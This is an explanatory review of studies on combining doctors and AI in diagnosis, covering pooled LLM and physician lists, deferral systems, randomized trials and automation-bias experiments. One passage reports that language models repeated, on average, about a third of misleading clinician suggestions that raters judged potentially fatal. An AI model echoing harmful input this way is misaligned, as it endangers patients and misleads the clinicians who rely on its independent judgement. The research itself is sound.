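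The best LLM left out the correct diagnosis in 34% of cases. A single physician gave it in about 30% of those, so both missed it in roughly 24% of all cases. If their errors were independent, both would have missed it in only 17% (the LLM's 34% miss rate times the physician's 49%). The gap arises because physicians were much less likely to give the correct diagnosis when the LLM had missed it. With five physicians, the share of cases that the LLM and every physician missed falls to about 15%.

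Zöller and colleagues also found that, when both diagnosticians were wrong, two LLMs chose the same wrong diagnosis more often than an LLM and a physician did. Doctors and models therefore tend to agree more on correct diagnoses than on wrong ones, and a doctor's agreement with a model is better evidence that a diagnosis is right than a second model's agreement. *Combining Insights From Multiple Large Language Models Improves Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024) had already tested pooling only LLMs, on 200 cases from the same platform. This also improves accuracy, but LLMs share more of their mistakes with each other than with doctors.

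These figures probably overstate the method's benefit. The platform's editors choose cases for their teaching value, which leaves out many of the routine cases common in clinics, and Zöller and colleagues call their gains an upper bound for that reason. The physicians could stop after one diagnosis, whereas every LLM gave five, so the 49% makes the doctors look worse than they were. The physicians also had no patient to examine or question, and careless answers would harm no one. The scoring weights all diseases equally, so a missed embolism counts no more than a missed case of eczema.

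The models are also old, since the team first posted the study in June 2024, as *Human-AI collectives produce the most accurate differential diagnoses*. Physicians added the least to the best of the five models, so they may add even less to today's. The closest newer figures are in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, for which Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested models from 2025 on 61 difficult cases published in the New England Journal of Medicine. GPT-5 on its own listed the correct diagnosis 75.5% of the time with its reasoning switched off and up to 82.5% with it on. But the study did not pool the models' lists with those of practising doctors, so it doesn't show how many of the remaining misses a doctor would have caught. Each hospital would have to measure that for itself, as Amoei and colleagues recommend.

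### Calling a second doctor only after a disagreement

Collecting several opinions on every patient is expensive. Zöller and colleagues point to a cheaper arrangement, the hybrid confirmation tree, in which a second doctor judges the case only if the first doctor and the AI disagree or the first doctor is unsure.

In the earlier example of 10,000 breathless patients, 500 of whom have a clot, the doctor and the AI disagree about 1,855 patients. If a second doctor settles only those disagreements, is as good as the first, and makes errors independently of both, the hospital misses 44 clots and raises 266 false alarms. Counting a miss as 20 false alarms, the harm score is 1,146, compared with 2,105 under the either rule.

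The weak point is the assumption that the second doctor errs independently. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) simulated committees from the answers of people in a cancer diagnosis experiment. Individuals without AI help were right 67.8% of the time, and a majority vote raised this to 70.5%. It would have reached 75.6% if their errors had been independent, so shared mistakes removed about two-thirds of the expected gain. Even so, keeping human and AI judgements separate may be better than the usual practice of showing people the AI's advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) found separate judgements more accurate.

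### Dividing the work

Another way to save doctors' time is deferral, in which the AI decides some cases alone and passes the others to a clinician. The system learns from archived cases where the clinician is more reliable. Its aim is to keep this total as small as possible:

total harm = sum over all patients of [(1 − d) × A + d × (D + c)]

Here d is 1 if the system passes the patient to the doctor and 0 if the AI decides. A is the harm the AI's decision would do, D is the harm the doctor's decision would do, and c is the cost of the doctor's time. The archive contains the true diagnosis, so A and D are known for every old case. For a new patient, the system has to set d without knowing the true diagnosis, and the simplest systems use only the AI's risk score. They divide the scores into ranges and send the doctor the patients in any range where, in the archive, the average of D plus c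 was lower than the average of A.

The next table splits the same 10,000 patients by AI score. The split is invented, but the totals match the earlier example. As before, a miss counts as much as 20 false alarms, and the doctor's time is ignored.

| AI score | Clot / no clot | AI: misses / false alarms | Doctor: misses / false alarms | AI's harm | Doctor's harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 / 7,800 | 40 / 0 | 15 / 550 | 800 | 850 |
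| Middle | 160 / 1,450 | 35 / 700 | 30 / 300 | 1,400 | 900 |
| High | 300 / 250 | 0 / 250 | 55 / 100 | 250 | 1,200 |

The doctor is better than the AI only in the middle range. If the doctor decides those cases and the AI decides the rest, the harm score is 1,950, compared with 2,450 for the AI alone and 2,950 for the doctor alone. The doctor also sees only 1,610 patients instead of 10,000. Peng and colleagues' theorem does not rule out this improvement, because the archive shows how the doctor's and the AI's judgements are related.

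Among low-scoring patients, the AI clears 40 people who have a clot, and the doctor would have caught 25 of them. Leaving the low-scoring patients to the AI is only narrowly the better choice. If a miss were more than 22 times as bad as a false alarm, the doctor should see them too.

The best-known system of this kind is CoDoC, which Dvijotham and colleagues (2023) presented in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*. It is added to an existing AI program and requires only the program's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis for each archived case. In British breast screening, two readers normally judge every scan and a further opinion settles disagreements. On archived scans from this screening, CoDoC cut false alarms by 25% without missing more cancers and reduced the clinicians' workload by 66%. For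 tuberculosis, it cut false alarms by 5% to 15% with three of the five commercial programs tested.

### Breast screening in Germany

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) had published a larger simulation a year earlier, in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*. In the German programme, two radiologists read each mammogram separately and a conference settles their disagreements. The team simulated replacing one radiologist's reading with one that combined the radiologist's decision with the AI's. The AI scores each mammogram from 0 to 1. It reports the mammogram as normal if the score is below a lower threshold and raises a warning if the score is above an upper threshold. In between, the radiologist's original decision stands.

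The team trained the AI and set the thresholds on mammograms from six screening sites, then tested the system at two others, on 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal mammograms. The table shows the results at those two sites for one reader, with three of the many possible pairs of thresholds.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Mammograms the AI correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 87.2% | 93.4% | none |
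| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Deferral, main setting | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Deferral, fewest readings | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Deferral, most cancers found | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

The AI alone had lower sensitivity and specificity than the radiologist, but the main setting improved both. With a single reader, the number of cancers detected rises from 872 to 898 per 1,000, and false alarms fall from about 660 to 570 per 10,000 healthy women. Both improved because the AI decided only the mammograms where its score was extreme, and on those it was more accurate than the radiologists. The improvement held at new sites, although the gain in sensitivity shrank from 4.0 percentage points to 2.6.

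The archive has a serious gap, however, because it includes only cancers that the screening programme found and omits any that both radiologists missed. "Sensitivity" here means the share of those known cancers that are detected, and the simulation can't show how many of the missed ones the AI would have caught. It also assumes that radiologists accept every all-clear and every warning from the AI, including the wrong ones. The radiologists' archived decisions come from ordinary workloads, whereas a radiologist who reads only the cases that are difficult for the AI might tire faster or concentrate better. Vara, the company developing the AI, paid for the study and employed several of its authors.

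In practice, Leibig and colleagues would keep the radiologist in charge. The AI would prefill normal reports for the mammograms it considered clear, and the radiologist would confirm them. It would show a warning only after the radiologist had judged a mammogram it found suspicious to be harmless. The Swedish MASAI trial has since tested a division of the work on real patients, and *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* examines AI in everyday use in Germany.

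### Who should go first, and how much to pass on

A deferral system can also start with the doctor, who passes uncertain cases to the AI. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* compared the two orders on chest X-rays of patients who might have acute respiratory distress syndrome, a life-threatening lung failure. Physicians alone were right 80.8% of the time and the AI alone 84.7%. Accuracy was 86.9% when the AI went first and passed uncertain cases to the physician, but 82.4% when the physician went first, which was worse than the AI alone. The AI was more accurate than the physicians, and going first let it decide up to 79% of the cases. The AI-first order was only slightly more accurate than the AI alone, and their confidence intervals overlap widely (83.5% to 90.3% for AI-first and 80.6% to 88.7% for the AI alone).

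How a system measures its own uncertainty greatly affects the doctors' workload. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) compared two systems that look for fluid around the lungs. Both reached an F1 score of 0.96 (a measure that combines sensitivity with the share of alarms that are right). The ordinary system referred 69% of patients to a doctor, while a version that also considered the uncertainty of each diagnosis referred only 36%.

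Deferral can work even when neither the AI nor the doctor is better overall. In *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, the late stage of liver scarring, and the AI was better at recognising the early stages. Dividing the scans between them reduced the number that needed a radiologist by 73.7% to 92.0%.

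### What changes when each sees the other's list

In *Physician input improves generative artificial intelligence models' diagnostic performance in solving complex clinical cases*, Lam, Calvo Latorre and colleagues (2025) went beyond simulation by showing real doctors a model's answers. They used 35 consecutive case records from Massachusetts General Hospital, published between November 2023 and September 2024. Resident physicians (doctors in specialist training) wrote their own lists of diagnoses, then revised them after seeing the list from OpenAI's o1, the best of five models tested. The revised lists were slightly longer, and more of them contained the correct diagnosis. The correct diagnosis stayed at about the same rank, so the model seems mainly to have reminded the residents of diseases they had not considered.

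*Impact of Large Language Model Assistance on Radiologists' Diagnostic Performance* found a similar effect in trainee radiologists diagnosing brain tumours. Their first choice was right 48.0% of the time before they saw a model's suggestions and 58.8% afterwards. The correct tumour was among their top three choices 62.5% of the time before and 81.1% afterwards, about the same as for fully qualified radiologists without help. In both studies the doctors judged each case twice, so part of the gain may have come from taking a second look. However, in *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians occasionally gave up a correct diagnosis for a wrong one that the AI had suggested.

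Lam and colleagues also tested the reverse, giving the models the residents' pooled lists. With these lists, the models ranked the correct diagnosis first more often and omitted it less often. A single resident's list sometimes improved the models' answers and sometimes made them worse.

Lopez and colleagues examined why, using 21 versions of eight models. Each model first judged a case alone, then judged it again with a clinician's list of diagnoses and an instruction to do its own analysis. The models included the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often when an expert's list contained it, and 5.4 points less often when the list left it out. That drop was 29.8 points for the older GPT-4o and almost zero for Gemini 3 Pro.

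Part of the 20.4 points comes from copying, which gives the expert no new information. The models also copied bad advice, repeating on average 32.1% of the misleading clinicians' suggestions that expert raters thought could be fatal. Running each model 20 times and keeping only the suggestions that appeared in more than half of the runs reduced this to 5.3%. A doctor who wants an independent check can also ask the model for its list before telling it what the doctor suspects, which preserves the separate opinions that pooling relies on.

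## Controlled experiments: does AI advice reduce doctors' errors?

In a controlled experiment, researchers give some doctors an AI system and others only their usual tools, then compare their answers to the same cases. Unlike in a simulation, doctors who have the AI see its advice and decide how to use it. If researchers assign the doctors at random, the two groups should otherwise be alike. The experiments below leave the AI's advice unaltered, unlike planted-error trials, in which researchers deliberately insert mistakes.

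### Two trials with no gain

The best-known experiment with a large language model took place in late 2023. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 US doctors to work with or without GPT-4. Both groups could use their usual reference sites and search engines. Each doctor had an hour for up to six written cases. The cases came from real patients and had never been public, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers. For each case, the doctors named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Graders scored every part of the answers without knowing which group had written them.

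The median score per case was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points (confidence interval −4 to 8), which does not rule out a modest benefit. The benefit could be larger for the final diagnosis. The odds that the final diagnosis was at least partly right were 1.9 times as high with GPT-4, but the confidence interval ran from 0.9 to 4.0.

Surprisingly, GPT-4 scored 92% on its own, while doctors who could use it did little better than colleagues without it. Those doctors may not have seen its best answers, because the researchers had refined their prompt over several rounds, whereas a doctor who types in a narrow question gets a narrow reply. The scoring also rewards completeness, which helps a model because it can fill in every box of a form without running short of time.

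The ALLIANCE trial, which Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues posted as a preprint in August 2026, tested a newer tool, Prof. Valmed, an LLM-based assistant that European regulators have cleared for medical use. In the trial, 82 doctors in Germany and Norway, about a quarter of them rheumatologists, diagnosed each of three published cases of rare rheumatic disease twice, first unaided and then with either Prof. Valmed or their usual resources. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) gives the main results.

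| Group | First choice right, unaided | First choice right, with help | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prof. Valmed | 22.2% | 33.3% | 94 seconds |
| Usual resources | 23.3% | 35.0% | 206 seconds |

Doctors with ordinary search tools (second row) improved as much as doctors with AI, so the 11-point gain came from looking things up and thinking again. Without this comparison group, the gain would have seemed to come from AI. Many experiments lack such a group, including the one in which Lam and colleagues showed residents o1's lists.

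The time saved is a real benefit, but the doctors' confidence rose more than their accuracy. According to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026), the average confidence of the doctors with Prof. Valmed rose from 39% to 57% after they used it, while their share of correct answers rose from 22% to 33%. An exploratory analysis found that they often relied on the tool too much and rarely too little. Prof. Valmed alone also made the right first choice 33.3% of the time, the same as the doctors who used it. That figure is based on only three cases and could change a great deal with different diseases.

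The two trials found no gain for nearly opposite reasons. In the first, GPT-4 was much better than the doctors, but they benefited little from it. In the second, doctors followed Prof. Valmed's advice even though it was no better than a doctor with a search engine. Persuading doctors to trust the AI more might have helped in the first trial but would have been useless or harmful in the second.

### Radiologists who discount better advice

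An experiment by the economist Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues measured both the quality of an AI program's advice and how doctors used it. They had 227 radiologists estimate the probability of disease from chest X-rays, with and without the program's estimate. The program was better than 78% of the radiologists at ranking sick patients above healthy ones, and its probabilities were closer to the truth than those of 90% of them. But seeing its estimates did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* (Ramesh, Manickavel and colleagues, 2026) summarises a talk on this work by Pranav Rajpurkar, one of its co-authors.

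Agarwal and colleagues explain this mainly by under-reliance, meaning that radiologists gave the program's estimate too little weight. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of pneumonia at 10% and a program that is usually more accurate puts it at 70%. The best estimate from both might be 50%, but the radiologist might move only to 20% and still send the patient home. Radiologists also tended to treat the two readings as independent evidence even though both came from the same image, an error called correlation neglect, so they may become too confident when the program agrees with them.

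An average effect of zero can also result from gains and losses that cancel out. When the radiologist was unsure and the program was confident, its advice cut errors by 10 percentage points. Rajpurkar therefore proposes showing the program's advice in those cases and withholding it in others.

A follow-up analysis of 140 radiologists found that years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI did not reliably predict who benefits from AI advice. Less accurate radiologists did not consistently benefit more, either. These data therefore offer little support for giving the advice only to junior staff on the assumption that they need it most.

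### Why relative ability decides the result

Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields and found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to beat both when people were more accurate than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

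Margondai, Rader and colleagues caution in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) that most of these experiments used simple classifiers that predate today's LLMs. The results also varied enormously between experiments, and chance explains almost none of that variation (I² = 97.7%), so the average is a poor forecast for any one tool. The dependence on relative ability is more trustworthy because it follows from arithmetic.

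The table gives a hypothetical example for AIs of increasing strength. A doctor and an AI disagree about 150 patients, and exactly one of them is right about each patient. Doctors are assumed to keep a correct judgement 90% of the time when the AI contradicts it, and to accept a correct AI judgement 40% of the time when it contradicts theirs. Both figures are close to those in Campagner and colleagues' datasets.

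| Only the doctor is right | Only the AI is right | Right answers, doctor with AI | Best arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 10 | 130 | Doctor alone |
| 100 | 50 | 110 | Doctor with AI |
| 70 | 80 | 95 | Doctor with AI |
| 50 | 100 | 85 | AI alone |
| 20 | 130 | 70 | AI alone |

The doctors respond to the AI's advice in the same way in every row. In the first row, the advice leads them to correct 4 mistakes and abandon 14 correct answers. In the last, it leads them to correct 52 mistakes and abandon very few correct answers. This is a large gain over the 20 right answers they would give alone, but they also reject 78 correct answers from the AI. If doctors respond this way, they and the AI do better together than either does alone only when the number of disagreements in which the AI is right is between 0.25 and 1.5 times the number in which the doctor is right.

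To beat the AI in the fourth row, doctors would have to accept more than 55% of its corrections without giving up any more of their own right answers. In the fifth row they would have to accept more than 86%.

Whether AI advice works also depends on what it is compared with. The doctors in the fourth row make 35 fewer errors with the advice than they would alone, and a hospital that doesn't intend to let the AI decide would count that as a success.

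### A collapsed lung on an X-ray

An experiment from Turkey tested AI advice on an urgent decision about pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. The air can collapse the lung, and if pressure builds, the patient's circulation can fail. A large pneumothorax is usually obvious on an X-ray, but a small one may be a faint line behind a rib.

Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026) sent 20 chest X-rays to 231 doctors in emergency departments for *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*. Ten of the patients had a pneumothorax, and in five it was subtle. For each X-ray, the doctors said that they saw a pneumothorax, that they didn't, or that they were unsure and would order a CT scan. They then saw the same X-ray with a commercial AI program's markings and said whether they would order a CT.

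Before seeing the AI's marks, the doctors recognised 54.8% of the subtle cases. Afterwards, they had either recognised or wanted to scan 85.0%. The figures rose from 49.9% to 79.7% for general practitioners, from 57.6% to 89.5% for emergency medicine residents, and from 62.6% to 92.1% for specialists. All three groups gained about 30 points, so here too the advice was still useful to experienced doctors.

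However, the 30-point rise overstates the program's contribution. The first figure leaves out doctors who were unsure and wanted a CT, which would have revealed the pneumothorax, while the second figure includes such doctors. Counting them both times gives a rise from 70.6% to 85.0%, which is still substantial at about 14 points. In 339 of 1,155 judgements of subtle cases, the doctor had said there was no pneumothorax, and in 211 of those the doctor asked for a CT after seeing the program's mark.

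Cırıl and colleagues had expected the program to reduce CT scans. Instead, the share of judgements that ended in a CT request rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. It rose by 25.3 percentage points among recent graduates and by 13 to 14 points among doctors with more experience. The published counts show where the 966 new requests went:

- 236 were for a pneumothorax that the doctor had missed.
- 541 were for a pneumothorax that the doctor had already recognised.
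- 189 were for patients without one.

Some of the 541 probably result from the questionnaire's design, because a doctor who first answered "yes, pneumothorax" had no way to add that they would also order a scan. About 30% of answer pairs were inconsistent in some way. Without those pairs, CT requests rose by only 5.1 points overall and by a negligible 0.3 points among patients without a pneumothorax, compared with 5.7 points in the full data.

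That difference matters in an ordinary emergency department, where far fewer than half of X-rays show a pneumothorax. If 100 patients in 10,000 had one, a rise of 5.7 percentage points among the other 9,900 would mean about 560 needless scans, compared with about 30 for a rise of 0.3 points.

The researchers chose only X-rays that the program had read correctly, so the doctors also never saw it make a mistake. The experiment measures how doctors respond to correct advice, and a program in real use would catch less. Cırıl and colleagues cite an evaluation of commercial programs in which sensitivity for small pneumothoraces ranged from 9% to more than 85%. A hospital using the weakest program would get few of the 211 rescues, and its doctors might be reassured when the program marked nothing.

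### Does a doctor make a stronger AI worse?

Goh and colleagues' results started an argument that has grown as models have improved. Andrew Parsons, a co-author, said in UVA Health's *Does AI Improve Doctors’ Diagnoses?* that "adding a human physician to the mix actually reduced diagnostic accuracy". If that is generally true, keeping doctors in charge of diagnosis leads to more deaths.

The trial is weak support for such a strong claim. Its formal comparison was between GPT-4 alone and doctors without GPT-4, and the estimated gap of 16 points had a confidence interval from 2 to 30. The trial also used only six cases. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) gave the same six to OpenAI's newer o1-preview in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, and it scored 97%. But the confidence interval for its lead over doctors with GPT-4 ran from −2 to 39 points, so even a lead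 that large could have been due to chance.

A second trial found a different pattern, in which GPT-4's advice improved doctors' scores and doctors using it did almost as well as GPT-4 alone. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, published in Nature Medicine, reports a trial in which 92 doctors decided what to do next for patients in five written cases, which involves weighing tests and treatments as well as naming a disease. Brodeur and colleagues give the median scores as 34% for doctors with ordinary resources, 41% for doctors with GPT-4 and 42% for GPT-4 alone.

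Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield interprets those figures less favorably. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Xing suggests that the doctors may have unconsciously deferred to GPT-4, since they scored about the same as it did. That is possible, but similar average scores do not prove it, because the doctors could have improved some answers and worsened others by the same amount. Only a case-by-case comparison would show which happened.

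*Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2025) found that medical students using an LLM were more accurate than both students using conventional resources and the LLM alone. In ALLIANCE, which some of the same researchers ran, qualified doctors using the AI were only as accurate as the AI alone. Differences in the cases and tools are more likely to explain these results than any fixed effect of adding a human.

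AI has probably become stronger relative to doctors since these trials. On the five cases where GPT-4 scored 42%, o1-preview scored 89%. Doctors who neither helped nor hindered GPT-4 could easily hold back a model that good, as in the last rows of the table above. They might also work with it differently, and *From Tool to Teammate* tested new ways of sharing the work in a trial with 70 clinicians. On written cases with complete information, a doctor who uses a much stronger model only as a reference will probably do worse than the model alone. We can infer little from this about bedside care, where someone must first gather the information.

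### From written cases to emergency patients

Brodeur and colleagues came closer to clinical practice by using the records of 76 randomly selected patients from the emergency department of a Boston hospital. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, and two experienced doctors read each record as it stood at three moments and listed possible diagnoses. Two other doctors graded the lists without knowing who had written them, and when asked to guess, they nearly always said they could not tell. The table shows how often each list contained the right diagnosis or something very close to it.

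| Stage | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead was largest at triage, when the least information was available. By admission, its lead over the better doctor was small. One patient with a clot in the lung began to recover and then got worse. KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026) reports that the medical team suspected the medication was failing. The model correctly pointed to the patient's history of lupus, an immune disease that can inflame the heart. The known clot had drawn attention away from another cause, and known heart failure can distract from a clot in the same way.

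In *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?*, published in You Can Know Things, Kristen Panthagani, who is training in emergency medicine, objected to the headlines. The two doctors were internal medicine specialists, who rarely work at triage. The task also differed from an emergency doctor's. When a patient has chest pain and there is room for five diagnoses, an emergency doctor lists the conditions that could kill the patient, even if heartburn is more likely. Such a list can be safer even if it scores badly. Panthagani would rather know how often the model misses a deadly diagnosis.

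In a separate experiment using 18 teaching cases, Brodeur and colleagues counted how many of the diagnoses a doctor must not miss appeared on each list of possible diagnoses. The median list from o1-preview included 92% of them. The model did not do significantly better than GPT-4, experienced doctors or residents, but so few cases could have hidden a real advantage. The evidence that the model names the right disease more often is therefore stronger than the evidence that it overlooks fewer dangerous ones.

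The study also tested the model and the doctors only separately. At triage, o1 missed the diagnosis in 25 of the 76 patients, and the first doctor found it in 42. Given those totals, the doctor may have correctly diagnosed all 25 of the patients o1 missed, or none of them. Xing makes the related complaint that nobody has analysed which patients the model gets wrong.

The most common reply to the study is that o1 worked from text that other people had produced. A nurse had asked the patient what was wrong, a doctor had listened to the lungs, and someone had decided which blood tests to order. Several experts quoted by the Science Media Centre make this point, and Brodeur and colleagues note that clinicians use sights and sounds that never reach the record. For the breathless man with heart failure, the decisive clue might be a swollen calf, but if nobody looks at his legs, the swelling won't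 be in the record the model reads.

Developers have begun to test systems that gather some of the information themselves. Microsoft's MAI-DxO asks questions and orders tests step by step before it gives a diagnosis. In the 2025 preprint, which Margondai and colleagues summarise, it was right in 80% to 85.5% of 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, while 21 doctors averaged 20%. A peer-reviewed version followed in October 2026. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) reports that the system was again more accurate than general doctors and chose tests with a lower estimated cost.

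The test conditions explain much of that gap. The journal picks its cases because they are unusual, and the doctors in the preprint were generalists who could not use a search engine or ask a colleague. In ALLIANCE, access to ordinary resources raised doctors' accuracy by half. MAI-DxO's lead shows that a machine can choose questions and tests well, but it doesn't show how far the machine would outperform a doctor working normally.

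MIRA, a system from Dresden and Heidelberg, was tested on more ordinary illnesses. The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* reports that it took histories, ordered tests and planned treatment for real emergency cases inside a simulated hospital record. On 311 cases it made the right diagnosis 87.8% of the time, compared with 78.1% for four experienced specialists under the same conditions. It also identified every patient who needed admission. It did worst on pneumonia, at 72.4%.

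These results only partly answer the objection that AI cannot gather information. A second AI system played MIRA's patients and revealed only what the original record contained. MIRA had to choose the right questions, but a human doctor had already examined the real patient and recorded the findings. If the doctor had overlooked a swollen calf, it would be missing from the simulation too. Like the Science study, this one compared AI with doctors and did not test how well the two would do together.

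*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports an experiment in Spain in which 13 family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In about half of the consultations, chosen at random, an assistant built on GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to perform. It had no access to the written case, so it depended on what the doctor elicited.

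The doctors' three final diagnoses included the right one 74.6% of the time with the assistant and 62.3% of the time without it. The confidence interval for the difference was about 3 to 23 percentage points. Consultations took 10.7% longer with the assistant. But the doctors without it could not look anything up, and ALLIANCE suggests that a search engine might have given them much of the same benefit. One of the three authors works for the company that makes the assistant.

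The assistant also ran hidden in the background of the other consultations, which allowed the researchers to compare mistakes. When its leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if the suggestion was visible and 38.8% of the time if it was hidden. The 17-point difference could be chance. In the hidden cases that matched, the doctors made the AI's mistake without seeing its suggestion, so checking the AI's advice more carefully would not have prevented those errors.

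## Do doctors notice when the AI is wrong?

Hospitals that use AI advice generally count on doctors to catch its mistakes. This works only if people review AI output effectively and consistently, and a brief from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that they do not always do so. Most experiments on AI advice cannot show whether doctors reliably catch its errors, because the AI in them is usually right. In the Turkish pneumothorax experiment, for example, the AI was right about every X-ray.

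To measure how well doctors correct an AI, researchers have to look at the cases where the AI is wrong. A high overall score for doctors working with AI isn't enough, because if the AI is right in 95 of 100 cases and the doctors accept every answer, they score 95% without catching a single error. But cases where the AI is wrong are scarce. The program in the earlier screening example missed only 12 clots among 10,000 breathless patients, so researchers would need more than 80,000 patients to see how doctors respond to 100 such misses.

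Researchers can plant errors among the AI's recommendations, so that a few dozen cases contain as many errors as years of ordinary use. They can also give some doctors right advice and others wrong advice on the same case, so that a difference in their answers can't come from the case itself. The drawbacks are that the errors are invented and far more common than a hospital would tolerate.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

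In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. They rated each mammogram on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images that helps doctors decide what to do next. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category. The group sizes come from a Radiological Society of North America press release, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

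| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were less likely to follow it, but they still chose the wrong category more than half the time. The least experienced were the most likely to follow a suggestion that rated the image as more suspicious than it was.

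These falls of 37 to 60 points overstate the harm of wrong advice. The radiologists never read the mammograms without suggestions, so nobody knows how they would have done alone. If the inexperienced group would have scored 60% unaided, for example, right suggestions raised their score by 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by 40. Choosing a neighbouring category also counts as an error, so a wrong category does not necessarily mean a missed cancer. Sánchez classes simulated reading experiments like this one as a "signal", which suggests a hypothesis but does not establish it.

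A newer experiment led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham did include unaided reading. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) reports that ten readers judged a set of mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI program. The program's errors were real, but the set contained unusually many of them. Among the 60 cases analysed, the program had missed 14 of 40 cancers and raised false alarms on 14 of 20 normal mammograms.

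On the 14 cancers the program missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% alone to 39% with the program. A typical reader found about ten of these cancers without the program and only five or six with it. This is much closer to a direct measurement of automation bias, because the readers had shown they could find the cancers.

But on the 14 normal mammograms that the program falsely marked as suspicious, the readers' specificity rose from 21% unaided to 39% with the program. One possible reason is that the program scores each mark, and a low score may reassure readers. On one normal mammogram, six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area unaided, but only two did so with the program's marks, which had scores of 10% and 35%. Readers may also have become less inclined to mark anything as suspicious, which would raise specificity and lower sensitivity.

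Readers can inspect a mark and dismiss it, but when the program misses a cancer, there is no mark to inspect. Eye tracking showed that readers made slightly fewer fixations per second on the cancers the program missed when they used it than when they didn't (0.44 against 0.47), and that the fixations were slightly shorter. These differences seem too small to explain by themselves why readers missed so many cancers. The exact size of the fall is uncertain because there were ten readers, who all read unaided first. Still, the asymmetry between false alarms and misses matters for the breathless man with heart failure, because a false alarm about a clot would probably get him a scan, while a false all-clear could lead his doctors to stop looking for one.

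### Wrong diagnoses from a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2026) tested whether doctors trained in AI notice such errors. The 44 participating physicians, all in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases and could choose to consult ready-made recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as the usual resources. Half of the physicians received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases, and the other half received unmodified recommendations.

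Physicians given the unmodified advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For choosing the most likely diagnosis, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

Both differences are averages over all six cases, but only three contained errors. If those three accounted for the whole gap in accuracy on the most likely diagnosis, the gap in those cases was about 37 points, and physicians still got the diagnosis right a little over half the time despite the wrong advice. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the averages also include physicians whom the errors could not have misled.

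Qazi and colleagues attribute the gap to automation bias. That would explain the whole gap only if physicians did as well without advice as with correct advice. The trial cannot show this, because both groups received AI advice. The registration, Akhtar and colleagues' *Trust or Verify?* (2025), describes the same two groups and no unaided group. Suppose physicians working alone would have been right 75% of the time in the three cases where one group received wrong advice. Then about 15 of the 37 points would come from the correct advice given to the other group, and about 21 from the harm done by the wrong advice. If physicians working alone would have been right only 54% of the time, the wrong advice did no harm.

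Other evidence makes that last possibility unlikely as a general rule. Readers in the Nottingham experiment did worse on cases the program missed than they had done alone. Jabbour and colleagues, who also measured unaided accuracy in their experiment on AI explanations, found that advice from a deliberately biased AI made clinicians less accurate. The Pakistani trial shows that wrong advice can still mislead physicians after 20 hours of training. It doesn't show whether the training helped, since everyone had taken the course.

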